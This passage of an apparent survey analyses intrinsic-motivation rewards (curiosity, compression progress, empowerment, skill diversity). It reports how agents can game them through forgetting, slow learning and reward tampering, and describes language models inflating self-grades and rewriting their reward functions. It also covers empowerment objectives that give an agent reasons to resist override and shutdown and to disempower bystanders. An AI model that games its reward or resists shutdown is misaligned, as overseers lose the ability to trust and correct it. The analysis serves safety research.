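| Second encrypted stream arrives | 1,005,256 | 1,005,256 | 0 |
| Its key arrives | 1,005,512 | 5,512 | 1,000,000 |

The agent soon learns that every stream hides zeros, but it still can't predict the next bits without the key, so the device never becomes boring. The agent can repeat the trick indefinitely, learning nothing of interest after the first round.

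The net reward is positive because both programs encode the same history, as Schmidhuber requires, so the reward doesn't fall when the agent takes in a million incompressible bits. If the reward were instead the decrease in the total length of the encoded history, including new data, the first stream would give a reward of −1,000,000 and its key would give 994,744, for a total of −5,256. But this version penalizes all new data that the agent can't already compress, so the best policy is to observe nothing new, which brings back the dark room problem.

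*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk, in which the agent records a long sequence from a pseudorandom number generator and then looks up the short seed that produced it. The paper also gives the strongest reply. If running time is ignored, a short program can try every possible seed and keep the one that matches the beginning of the sequence. The sequence was therefore compressible before the agent looked up the seed, and learning the seed allows no further compression.

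The measure in Schmidhuber's appendix counts computation time, adding one bit for every doubling. With a 256-bit key, trying 2²⁵⁶ keys at roughly 2⁸ steps each adds 264 bits, while decrypting a million bits directly adds about 20. The key's arrival then yields a gain of about 244 bits, instead of 995,000 when time is ignored. In Looks's example, an n-bit seed generates a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, and the gain is only about log n.

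The reply fails for the agents the proposal is meant for. A real agent can't search 2²⁵⁶ keys, so until the key arrives, the program it has stores the whole stream. Looks suggests weighting progress by the importance of the data, giving no weight to pseudorandom sequences and some to books or faces. This would stop the trick, but the designer would again have to decide in advance what matters.

Experiments suggest that people and many animals discount a reward t steps away by a factor closer to 1/(1 + t) than to the standard γᵗ. Suppose a quick glance at a painting offers 10 units of insight, and patient study offers 15 three steps later. Under 1/(1 + t), study is worth 1.07 and the glance 0.91 when viewed ten steps before the glance. When the glance becomes available, it is worth 10 and study 3.75, so the viewer abandons the plan to study. With γᵗ and γ = 0.9, study is worth more at both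 times. Looks concludes that people prefer works that limit how fast they can be understood, even when this lowers the total reward.

### Forgetting, slow learning and delayed discoveries

The encrypting device postpones a discovery until it is worth more. An agent could get the same effect by managing its own learning.

An agent rewarded for compression progress can get more reward by delaying its discoveries. Suppose a regularity saves one bit per observation. An agent that finds it after 10 observations gets a reward of 10 bits, and one that finds it after 10,000 gets 10,000. Later observations add no reward, because the agent's old program already exploits the regularity. Discounting limits the useful delay but doesn't eliminate it. At γ = 0.999, the best time for the discovery is after about 1,000 observations. Forgetting can also increase reward. An agent that forgets the regularity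 after 1,000 observations loses 1,000 bits of reward, but gains 2,000 if it finds the regularity again after a total of 2,000 observations.

A reward for prediction error favors slow learning, because the total reward is the area under the learning curve. For the deterministic machine from the section on surprise, the error halves with every look, and the total reward is 2. If the error fell by only 10% per look, the total would be 10. Subtracting the noise doesn't change this, because slower learning still accumulates more excess error.

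If the designer instead measures error on a fixed set of test cases and rewards the agent by how much that error falls at each step, with a negative reward when it rises, the rewards add up to the first error minus the last, however slowly the agent learns. An agent that forgets and relearns loses as much reward as it regains, and with discounting it ends up with less, because the loss comes first. Two common adjustments remove this protection. If the designer sets negative rewards to zero, the agent loses nothing by forgetting and can gain 0.8 per cycle by letting its error swing between 0.2 and 1. If the designer caps the reward at 1 per step, an improvement that would otherwise earn 10 earns only 1 when it happens in a single step, but almost 10 when the agent spreads it over ten steps.

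Information gain has the firmest limit, because its expected total can't exceed the entropy of an ideal agent's prior. This limit assumes that the agent updates on everything it has seen. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) emphasizes that real agents consist of parts that can change. Memory is one of these parts, so the assumption can fail.

If an agent can erase its memory, the choice between the two definitions of information gain matters. Suppose the agent with the 90/10 coin resets its belief from 90% to 50% and then tosses again. A reward for falling entropy subtracts 0.53 bits for the reset and adds them back after the toss. A reward for divergence, if the system also computes it for the reset, adds 0.74 bits for forgetting and 0.53 for relearning, and the agent can repeat this cycle forever.

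| Reward | Forgetting and relearning | Learning slowly | Delaying discoveries | Limit on undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Pays | Pays | Pays | None |
| Fall in error on a fixed test | Cancels out | No effect | No effect | Initial error |
| The same, with negative rewards set to zero | Pays | No effect | No effect | None |
| Compression progress on a growing history | Pays if the history has grown | Pays | Pays | None |
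| Expected information gain, complete memory | Impossible | No effect | No effect | Entropy of the prior |

### When agents act on the incentive

An agent can deliberately exploit these formulas if it plans ahead and can predict its own learning. Schmidhuber's design partly allows this, because the part that chooses actions can observe the compressor's current state and so predict where rewards will shrink. Many practical agents only adjust their behavior to rewards that the training algorithm treats as fixed. These agents may never plan to forget anything, but training can still favor the ones that forget.

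Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior present if the behavior would improve the score, revealed if the learner would learn the behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

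One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating now but lowers the next step's reward by one point. An agent therefore averages 0 per step if it always cooperates and −½ if it always defects. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate reward counts and the agent should defect. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

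The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better over time and were copied, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Replacing learners after every step had a similar effect, perhaps because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step earlier and is now receiving the benefit. Simple Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, showed the same failure without any population, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

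In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. The simulation guaranteed some shift, because showing users an article increased their interest in its topic. The additional shift occurred only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak learners can't exploit the incentive to change users' interests.

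Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the next learner got the benefit of one learner's investment. This returned behavior in the simple tests to nearly normal, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotating learners didn't work well in the news simulation.

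The same mechanism could reward slow learning. If a developer compared several learning rates and kept the runs with the highest total reward for prediction error, this would favor agents that learn badly, even though none of them planned to.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) identifies which designs remove the incentive for agents that plan to interfere with their reward. In the paper's grid world, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles changes the reward function directly. The best policy for a standard agent is to change the reward function so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds, then collect both.

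Everitt and colleagues propose instead an agent that judges all future outcomes by its present reward function. One version foresees that a changed reward function would change its later actions, so it protects the present one by avoiding the user, and it collects rocks. A second version plans as though its later actions would still serve the present function. It has no incentive to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds. The second version is guaranteed to lack these incentives only if the reward depends only on the state and the reward function does not directly affect the state.

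Freezing a behavior-dependent reward has much the same effect. If a curious agent plans with its present prediction errors held fixed, it can't raise its planned reward by forgetting something later. But an agent that also foresees how learning will change its interests has a reason to stop its model from learning, just as the rock collector has a reason to avoid the user. Freezing also doesn't address selection between training runs.

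Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence about the intended reward. This agent has no incentive to falsify the evidence, but it does have an incentive to gather more, and they warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

Experiments with language models confirm that training alone can produce such shortcuts. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Its accuracy was 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. Llama's grades for its summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. Much of the inflation was therefore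 ordinary overconfidence, and the reward added the rest. A model that inflated its grades could still do the task, as Mistral did when it got 75% of its arithmetic right.

Giving oneself a high grade takes no planning, unlike finding and rewriting the code that computes a reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues that comes closer to such rewriting. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but neither retraining the models not to game tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review treats the evidence as weak, partly because ordinary training may never produce such a series of tasks.

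## Rewarding control over the future (empowerment)

Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions could determine what happens next. An agent earns nothing for watching television static, because it can't influence the pattern. But the reward also gives the agent a direct reason to keep its options open, collect resources and avoid shutdown. Some researchers instead reward an assistant for the empowerment of the person it serves. The assistant may then give that person options they have no use for, or take options away from someone else.

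### Counting reachable states

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the environment as a communication channel. The agent puts in a sequence of n actions, and the state n steps later comes out. The greatest mutual information between the two is the capacity of the channel. In terms of entropies, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of [ H(sₙ) − H(sₙ ∣ a₁…aₙ) ]

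where the agent starts in s and p can be any way of choosing the actions, including a random one.

In a deterministic world, the actions fix the final state, so the entropy of the final state given the actions is zero. The entropy of the final state itself is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as Ji, Levine and colleagues note in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026).

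For example, suppose a robot on a 5 × 5 grid can step in four directions or stay where it is:

| Moves ahead | Squares reachable from the center | Empowerment (bits) | Squares reachable from a corner | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 | 15 | 3.91 |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 | 25 | 4.64 |

With a horizon of four moves, the center is the best position. With eight moves, the robot can reach every square from any other, so all squares are equally good.

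Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose the floor is slippery, and half the time a random one of the five moves replaces the one the robot chose. From the center, its chosen move then happens 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The second entropy rises from zero to 1.77 bits, so one-move empowerment falls from 2.32 to 0.55 bits.

A television showing static adds the same amount to both entropies, so their difference doesn't change. If the screen shows one of 1,000 random images whatever the agent does, each entropy rises by 9.97 bits. A remote control with a separate button for each of ten channels gives the agent log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of empowerment. A single button that picks one of the ten channels at random, like the one in Burda and colleagues' maze, gives only 0.76 bits, because the agent controls whether the channel changes but not which channel it changes to.

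Empowerment therefore draws an agent to randomness only as far as the agent can control it. But it gives the agent no reason to prefer control over important things to control over trivial ones. The dial with 1,000 settings is worth almost 10 bits to an agent that can turn it to any setting within its horizon. If the designer measures empowerment over sensor readings, a delusion box that displays any of 1,000 images on request is worth just as much. The knowledge-seeking agent had little use for the box because it already knew what it had programmed, but an agent that maximizes empowerment is rewarded for being able to control the images.

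### Potential and effective empowerment

The distribution p that achieves the maximum is used only to score a state, and the agent never has to follow it. Ji and colleagues call the resulting score maximum potential empowerment, to distinguish it from effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows.

A robot that always stays in the center of the grid has a potential empowerment of 2.32 bits over one move, but its effective empowerment is zero because its actions never vary. If it stays 60% of the time and takes each of the four steps 10% of the time, its effective empowerment is 1.77 bits. Its effective empowerment reaches 2.32 bits only if it chooses all five moves equally often.

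Effective empowerment therefore always depends on current behavior. The reward for a single step is

log [ p(s′ ∣ s, a) / p(s′ ∣ s) ]

where p(s′ ∣ s) averages over the agent's own choices. In a deterministic world where every action leads somewhere different, this equals −log π(a ∣ s), the bonus for random actions. If ten doors all lead to the same room, it is zero. The ten interchangeable doors that attracted the maximum-entropy agent are worth nothing here. For a single choice, freezing the reward is harmless, because the term it leaves out is a constant, as it was for entropy.

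The two versions lead to different behavior. Ji and colleagues describe a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the top, where all the paths begin, and stays there, while one rewarded for effective empowerment goes down by a different path each time. Most practical methods maximize effective empowerment. According to *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), methods that learn a set of distinct skills do not maximize potential empowerment, though they can help estimate it.

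### Is a central position useful?

The usual argument for potential empowerment is that an agent with many options is ready for whatever task comes next. Ji and colleagues examine this mathematically. They let the agent choose among whole policies instead of fixed action sequences, and they measure the result by the occupancy distribution. Empowerment then equals a kind of radius:

E(s) = min over q of max over d of D(d ‖ q)

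Here d ranges over the occupancy distributions the agent can achieve from s, and q is the distribution closest to all of them at once. A state has high empowerment if the agent can move far from q in many directions when starting from that state.

For environments with a finite number of states, they also prove that empowerment guarantees some readiness for rewards revealed later. Suppose the agent first learns a set of skills, then finds out the reward for each state and picks the best skill. If the rewards are random and favor no state in advance, the agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information between skills and outcomes, measured in nats.

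This is only a lower bound, and a state with higher empowerment can be a worse place to wait for a task. Suppose that from one state the agent can reach either of two destinations without fail, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. From another it can aim for any of three, but it reaches its target 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, which gives it 0.66 bits. If the destinations' rewards are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the agent can expect a reward of 0.56 from the first state and 0.59 from the second, even though the second has less empowerment.

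The guarantee doesn't hold in continuous spaces. A robot arm that can stop at a million distinguishable positions within a millimeter has about 20 bits of empowerment, but no ordinary task depends on which one it chooses. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit for smoothly varying rewards shrinks toward zero. The same can happen with a finite number of states if the rewards vary only in ways the agent can't influence.

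### Idle options, keys and off switches

An agent that collects potential empowerment at every step earns reward for having options, and it often loses reward by using them. Suppose it stands in a hallway with ten doors that lock behind it. It can go through any door or stay, so it has eleven possible next states, which gives 3.46 bits of empowerment. Inside each room it can only switch a light on or off, which gives 1 bit. Entering any room lowers its reward by 2.46 bits per step from then on, so the agent stays in the hallway. If the designer adds empowerment to a task reward with a weight of 0.1, the agent enters a room only when the task reward there is at least 0.25 per step higher than in the hallway.

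*Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, describes the conflict in general terms. Once an agent selects actions to achieve an objective, the range of actions open to it shrinks, and so does its empowerment. The effective version is less passive, but *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can still remain in a small area and keep switching among the many states within reach.

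The same reward favors collecting resources. In one of Ji and colleagues' grid worlds, a key at the top of a hallway gives access to extra areas. The agent rewarded for potential empowerment picked up the key and then went to the center of the room, although no task required either. In a deterministic world, doubling the number of reachable states adds one bit of empowerment. Each further bit therefore takes twice as many new states as the last, but reaching more states always increases the reward.

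The reward falls when people interfere with the robot. A person who overrides half of its moves at random has the same effect as the slippery floor, cutting its one-move empowerment from 2.32 to 0.55 bits. Shutdown leaves only one reachable state, so empowerment falls to zero. For the robot in the center of the grid with a four-move horizon and γ = 0.99, permanent shutdown would reduce the discounted reward by 464 bits. An agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to prevent people from overriding its moves or shutting it down.

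These incentives follow from the formula, but the evidence that agents act on them comes mainly from very small environments where researchers can compute empowerment exactly.

### Seeking power as a means and as an aim

Discussions of AI risk usually treat power as a means to other goals. The argument is that whatever an agent wants, it can achieve more of it if it has more resources and options, and it has to stay switched on to achieve it. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this idea in 2021, with theorems about how often optimal policies keep options open. When an agent is rewarded for its own empowerment, power is the goal itself, so this argument isn't needed to explain why the agent would seek it.

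Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that this direct motive also exists in ideal agents that nobody designed to have it. They study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that doesn't search through all possible plans. It predicts its own future actions with a weighted average of candidate policies, written ζ, and improves on what it predicts. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the divergence between the optimal policy π* and ζ. They then consider variational empowerment, a lower bound on mutual information that replaces an exact probability with a learned guess. If ζ plays the part of the guess, then

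variational empowerment = mutual information − D(π* ‖ ζ)

with the divergence added up over the steps. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence goes to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment and that seeking power is a direct consequence.

Elliot Catt and colleagues had earlier proved that, under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. The link to empowerment is an interpretation, and it is incomplete. The lower bound becomes exact when the divergence vanishes, but the mutual information need not grow. If the mutual information stays at 1 bit while the divergence falls from 0.5 to 0, variational empowerment doubles from 0.5 to 1, yet the agent has no more control than before. Equal performance also doesn't imply that the divergence vanishes, since two policies can choose different actions and earn the same reward.

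The conclusion also conflicts with the convergence result. If a locked cell with only one possible action gives the most reward, AIXI enters it, and an agent that performs equally well must do the same, giving up its other options for reward. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as "primarily conceptual". Their argument does apply to an agent with an explicit empowerment bonus, which would choose the region with more options whenever two regions give the same reward.

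Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the argument that agents will seek power as a means. He accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it, and denies even more strongly that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. In his view, neither the informal arguments nor Turner and colleagues' theorems show that AI systems would lack such scruples.

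He argues in part that modern systems understand instructions better than the simple agents in well-known examples of misbehavior. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how a more capable system would act with real tools, because a model can state the right principle in conversation and still break it during a task. The distinction between what would be useful and what an agent will pursue doesn't depend on this example.

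An agent whose only objective is its own empowerment has no scruples to weigh against power, unlike a person who likes money but doesn't rob banks. An agent that gets empowerment as a small bonus on top of other goals is closer to that person. How much power the first agent pursues depends on its horizon and its environment. A robot that looks four moves ahead on a small grid moves to the center square and stays there, but with a longer horizon and more to control, the same objective has no natural stopping point.

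### Empowering someone else

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment may be dangerous, so a designer can reward it for increasing a person's empowerment instead. Suppose boxes hem a person in on all four sides. The person can reach only the square they are on, so their empowerment is zero. An assistant that removes one box raises it to 1 bit, and one that removes all four raises it to 2.32 bits. The assistant can do this without guessing where the person wants to go.

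*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. A second language model estimates how likely each continuation of the programmer's code is, and the assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose likelihood stays above a threshold. Predictable code involves few meaningful choices, so the assistant writes it and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

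Not knowing the person's goals has a drawback. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which the assistant decides which of two interfaces works. One lets the person reach any of four goals. The other blocks all four and has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person has three steps and can flip at most one switch at each.

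Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count every distinguishable course of events. The switches allow eight choices at each of three steps, so there are 8³ = 512 possibilities, or 9 bits. The useful interface lets the person reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or do nothing, which makes 13 possibilities, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore turns on the switches and blocks the goals. Counting only final states, as in the 2005 definition, doesn't change the choice. The switches can end in 64 different positions, or 6 bits, while the useful interface has five possible final states, or 2.32 bits.

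Rewarding the assistant for how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the outcome can reveal the goal even when the person fails to attain it. If someone rewires a two-button interface so that each button delivers what the other should, an observer can still infer the person's goal from the outcome. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, the outcome reveals 0.9 bits about the goal both before and after such a swap, but the person's success rate drops from 90% to zero. They conclude that only a measure of whether people can attain their goals gives a positive guarantee.

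### Bystander disempowerment

Help for one person can also come at another's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define bystander disempowerment as

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

where J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, discounted and added up over an episode. The reference assistant acts at random in the same environment. If D_B is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

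Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant, by a discounted total of η, and that everything else it does differently gains the bystander at most ε. The bystander ends up with less empowerment if

ηδ > ε.

If each of five extra harmful actions loses 0.2 bits, the total loss is 1 bit, which outweighs other gains of up to 0.6 bits. The proof only compares losses with gains, so the theorem doesn't predict when an assistant will choose harmful actions.

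To find out how often it happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander take the shortest route to their own goals, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. In 400 randomly generated 5 × 5 layouts, 100 for each level of assistant ability, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often each disempowered the bystander:

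| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates range from 27% to 96%, but never exceed 56% for the assistant rewarded for empowerment. Its rate fell significantly when it could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help is less likely to get in the bystander's way. The power to freeze the bystander for three steps affected the two assistants very differently. The goal-inferring assistant may have treated the bystander's movements as a disturbance to eliminate. The empowerment assistant computed the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, which may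 have removed its reason to interfere. Yang and colleagues proposed these explanations but did not test them separately.

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Others arranged boxes into a narrow passage and waited inside. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it didn't benefit the user.

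The experiments measure something slightly different from the definition. The user and the bystander follow nearly deterministic routes, so their true effective empowerment would be close to zero. Yang and colleagues' estimator instead tries each possible first action, lets everyone move at random for the rest of the three-step horizon, and measures how much information the final position carries about the first action. The assistant's learned behavior therefore affects the score only through the situations it creates. The definition counts any decrease in empowerment, however small, so the percentages show how often harm occurs, not how serious it is. The generator also started every user in a spot that boxes could block, which may make conflicts more common than in ordinary settings.

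One remedy is to reward the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In a test with 110 other layouts, the original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward. The combined objective also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do.

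### A fair total of human power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces both the channel capacity and the simple sum. It builds on the idea, also found in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), that power is the effective number of goals a person can achieve.

Let C(g) be the discounted probability that a person would reach goal g if they pursued it, according to the robot's model of human behavior. That person's power is

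I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

with the sum over all possible goals and ζ > 1. With ζ = 2, someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone who can reach any of four goals with a probability of ½ has none, because 4 × (½)² = 1. The formula favors reliable options over a large number of doubtful ones.

Human power at one moment is then

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

with the sum over all people. The parameter ξ controls the aversion to inequality. With two people and ξ = 1:

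| Power of each person (bits) | Simple sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | −0.09 |

A robot maximizing P would be less ready to trade away a bystander's last options than one maximizing a sum. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain for up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with 1 bit can make up for it. With ξ = 2, that means up to three others.

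The long-term objective combines P over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ) )^ρ ]

where larger values of η and ρ increase the aversion to periods of low power and to risk. The robot tends toward actions with higher L but doesn't always choose the highest, in case the formula misses something important. Heitzig and Potham derive most of these forms from axioms, such as the requirement that shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P.

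They then work out what a robot with this objective would do in simple situations. It would limit how many options it offers people to account for human error, whereas an empowerment maximizer would offer as many as possible. If a person is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, and ζ = 2, the robot offers about six options. It would also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99, acting on the first command gives a discounted success rate of 0.891. One confirmation raises it to 0.964, and a second lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay, so the robot asks once. It would also commit to predictable behavior, since people can plan better around a robot they understand.

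Heitzig and Potham find that the robot would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It leaves even the pause button working only if people rarely use it. In their example, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the chance of a pause at each step must be below about 1 in 11.

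The objective as stated seems stricter than that. The paper's proof scores a power of y bits as −y^(−ξη), but the formula for L gives −2^(−ξηy). With the second expression and ξη = 1, the limit in the same example drops to about 1 in 1,000. If the help were worth only 2 bits, the limit would be about 1 in 3. Under either version, the robot becomes less willing to accept a pause as people depend on it more.

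Heitzig and Potham name other weaknesses. The robot might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. It might gain more power for itself than for humans, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Errors in its model of human behavior could lead it to "wishful thinking" about what people can achieve. They describe the objective as a case of performative reinforcement learning, in which a stable policy need not be optimal, because the robot's own policy changes how much power people have. The paper contains no experiments with trained systems.

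They also expect difficulties over who counts as human and how many people there should be. In the formula for P, each additional person adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers P. Two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1, and three such people give 0.42. A robot that could influence the birth rate would therefore have a reason to keep the population small.

The choice of possible goals is another problem. If the designer lists 1,000 slightly different versions of the same dinner as separate goals, a person who can have any of them gains 10 bits, as the agent did from the dial. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could game the choice of goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state of the world model as a possible goal, as one alternative. The designer then doesn't have to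 list goals, but the result depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

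## Rewarding diversity of skills and answers

Empowerment scores a state by how many outcomes an agent could bring about from it. A related objective trains the agent to produce those outcomes by rewarding it for learning behaviors, called skills, that lead to different states. Developers use similar rewards to get varied answers from language models. In both cases the result depends on how the reward measures difference, because trivial or worthless differences can count as much as useful ones.

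### Skills a classifier can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots without any task reward. Their method, DIAYN, gives the policy a label z along with the state, so a single network can hold many skills. A second network, the classifier q, tries to work out the label from the state alone. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a label at random, say one of ten, and keep it for the whole run.
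2. Let the policy act with this label as part of its input.
3. After each action, give the agent a reward of log q(z ∣ s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label.
4. Update the policy to earn more reward, and train the classifier to recognize the labels better.

With ten equally likely labels, the reward is zero when the classifier gives the true label a probability of 10%, which is no better than guessing. It rises to 1.61 nats at 50% and 2.30 nats at 100%. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the average reward is the mutual information between skills and states:

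I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z ∣ S)

The first term is fixed at ln 10 because the labels stay equally likely. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, also learned how often to draw each label. It drew the most distinctive skills more often, so those got more training, and it soon used only a few. Eysenbach and colleagues avoided this by fixing the probabilities. They also added a bonus for random actions within each skill.

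A simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forward and backward, do flips and fall over. A one-legged robot learned to hop and dive, and a four-legged one to jump and walk in curves. In several standard tasks, one of the skills solved the task even though the robot had never received the task's reward.

### Ten poses

With ten skills, the mutual information can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and it reaches this maximum when the classifier is never wrong. A robot could stand still and bend one leg to a different angle for each label. If its sensors can distinguish the ten angles, these poses score 2.30 nats, as much as ten useful behaviors would.

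Poses can even score higher than walks because the classifier can recognize them sooner. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, and the classifier can't distinguish ten walks until step 20 but recognizes the poses after two steps. The walks then earn about 184 nats per run and the poses about 226.

*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports this behavior in experiments. A version of DIAYN with continuous labels, tested on the four-legged robot, learned only to strike postures in place. Rescaling the states doesn't change mutual information, so maximizing it doesn't favor large movements over small ones. Training therefore tends to find whichever distinguishable behaviors are easiest to learn.

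The training loop also tends to lock in the first differences that appear between skills. With an accurate classifier, the frozen reward is proportional to the derivative of the mutual information, and mutual information is convex in the skills' occupancy distributions, like the reward for certainty that kept the hallway agent in one room. If the skill with label 1 happens to bend a leg slightly more than the others, the classifier learns to associate that angle with label 1, and the policy then gets more reward for bending the leg further.

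Eysenbach and colleagues recognized that distinguishable skills need not be meaningfully different. Their bonus for random actions pushes skills apart, since random leg movements would make ten poses one degree apart hard to distinguish. But the poses only need to be spaced more widely, so the robot can still earn the reward without going anywhere. Another remedy is to give the classifier only the robot's position on the floor. The robot then learns to travel, but it isn't rewarded for learning skills that don't involve moving around.

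### Paying for distance

Later methods often replace the numbered label with a direction. The label z is an arrow of length 1, and a network φ turns each state into a point on a map. If Δ is the displacement on this map from the start of a run to its end, one mutual-information objective is

−½ ‖Δ − z‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½

The first term rewards movement in the direction of the arrow, while the second penalizes distance. Without the constant, one unit of movement in the right direction scores 0.5, and two units score 0. The map can have any scale, so bending a leg slightly may count as a whole unit.

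Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery (LSD), the method that Park and colleagues proposed in 2022, drops the distance penalty and fixes the scale. The reward for each step is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

and two states may be no farther apart on the map than they really are. A change of 0.1 in the robot's state can then earn at most 0.1, while a change of 10 can earn up to 10. Without discounting, the rewards over a run add up to Δ·z, so walking away and back earns nothing.

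The designer still has to decide how to measure distance. LSD uses the Euclidean distance between vectors of sensor readings, so measuring position in centimeters instead of meters can multiply the reward for the same walk by up to 100. With camera images, the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how far the robot has moved. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) learns a distance that is larger for changes that are harder to achieve.

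*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. Its reward has the same formula as LSD's, but states one step apart may be at most one unit apart on the map. A robot that reaches a pose in five steps and holds it can therefore earn at most 5, while one that keeps getting farther away for 200 steps can earn up to 200. The number of steps doesn't depend on the units or the camera's colors, but it does depend on how a device works. If the agent can turn the dial with 1,000 settings to any position in one move, it can earn at most 1 from the dial, but if it has to turn the dial one notch at a time, it can earn up to 999 by going from one end to the other.

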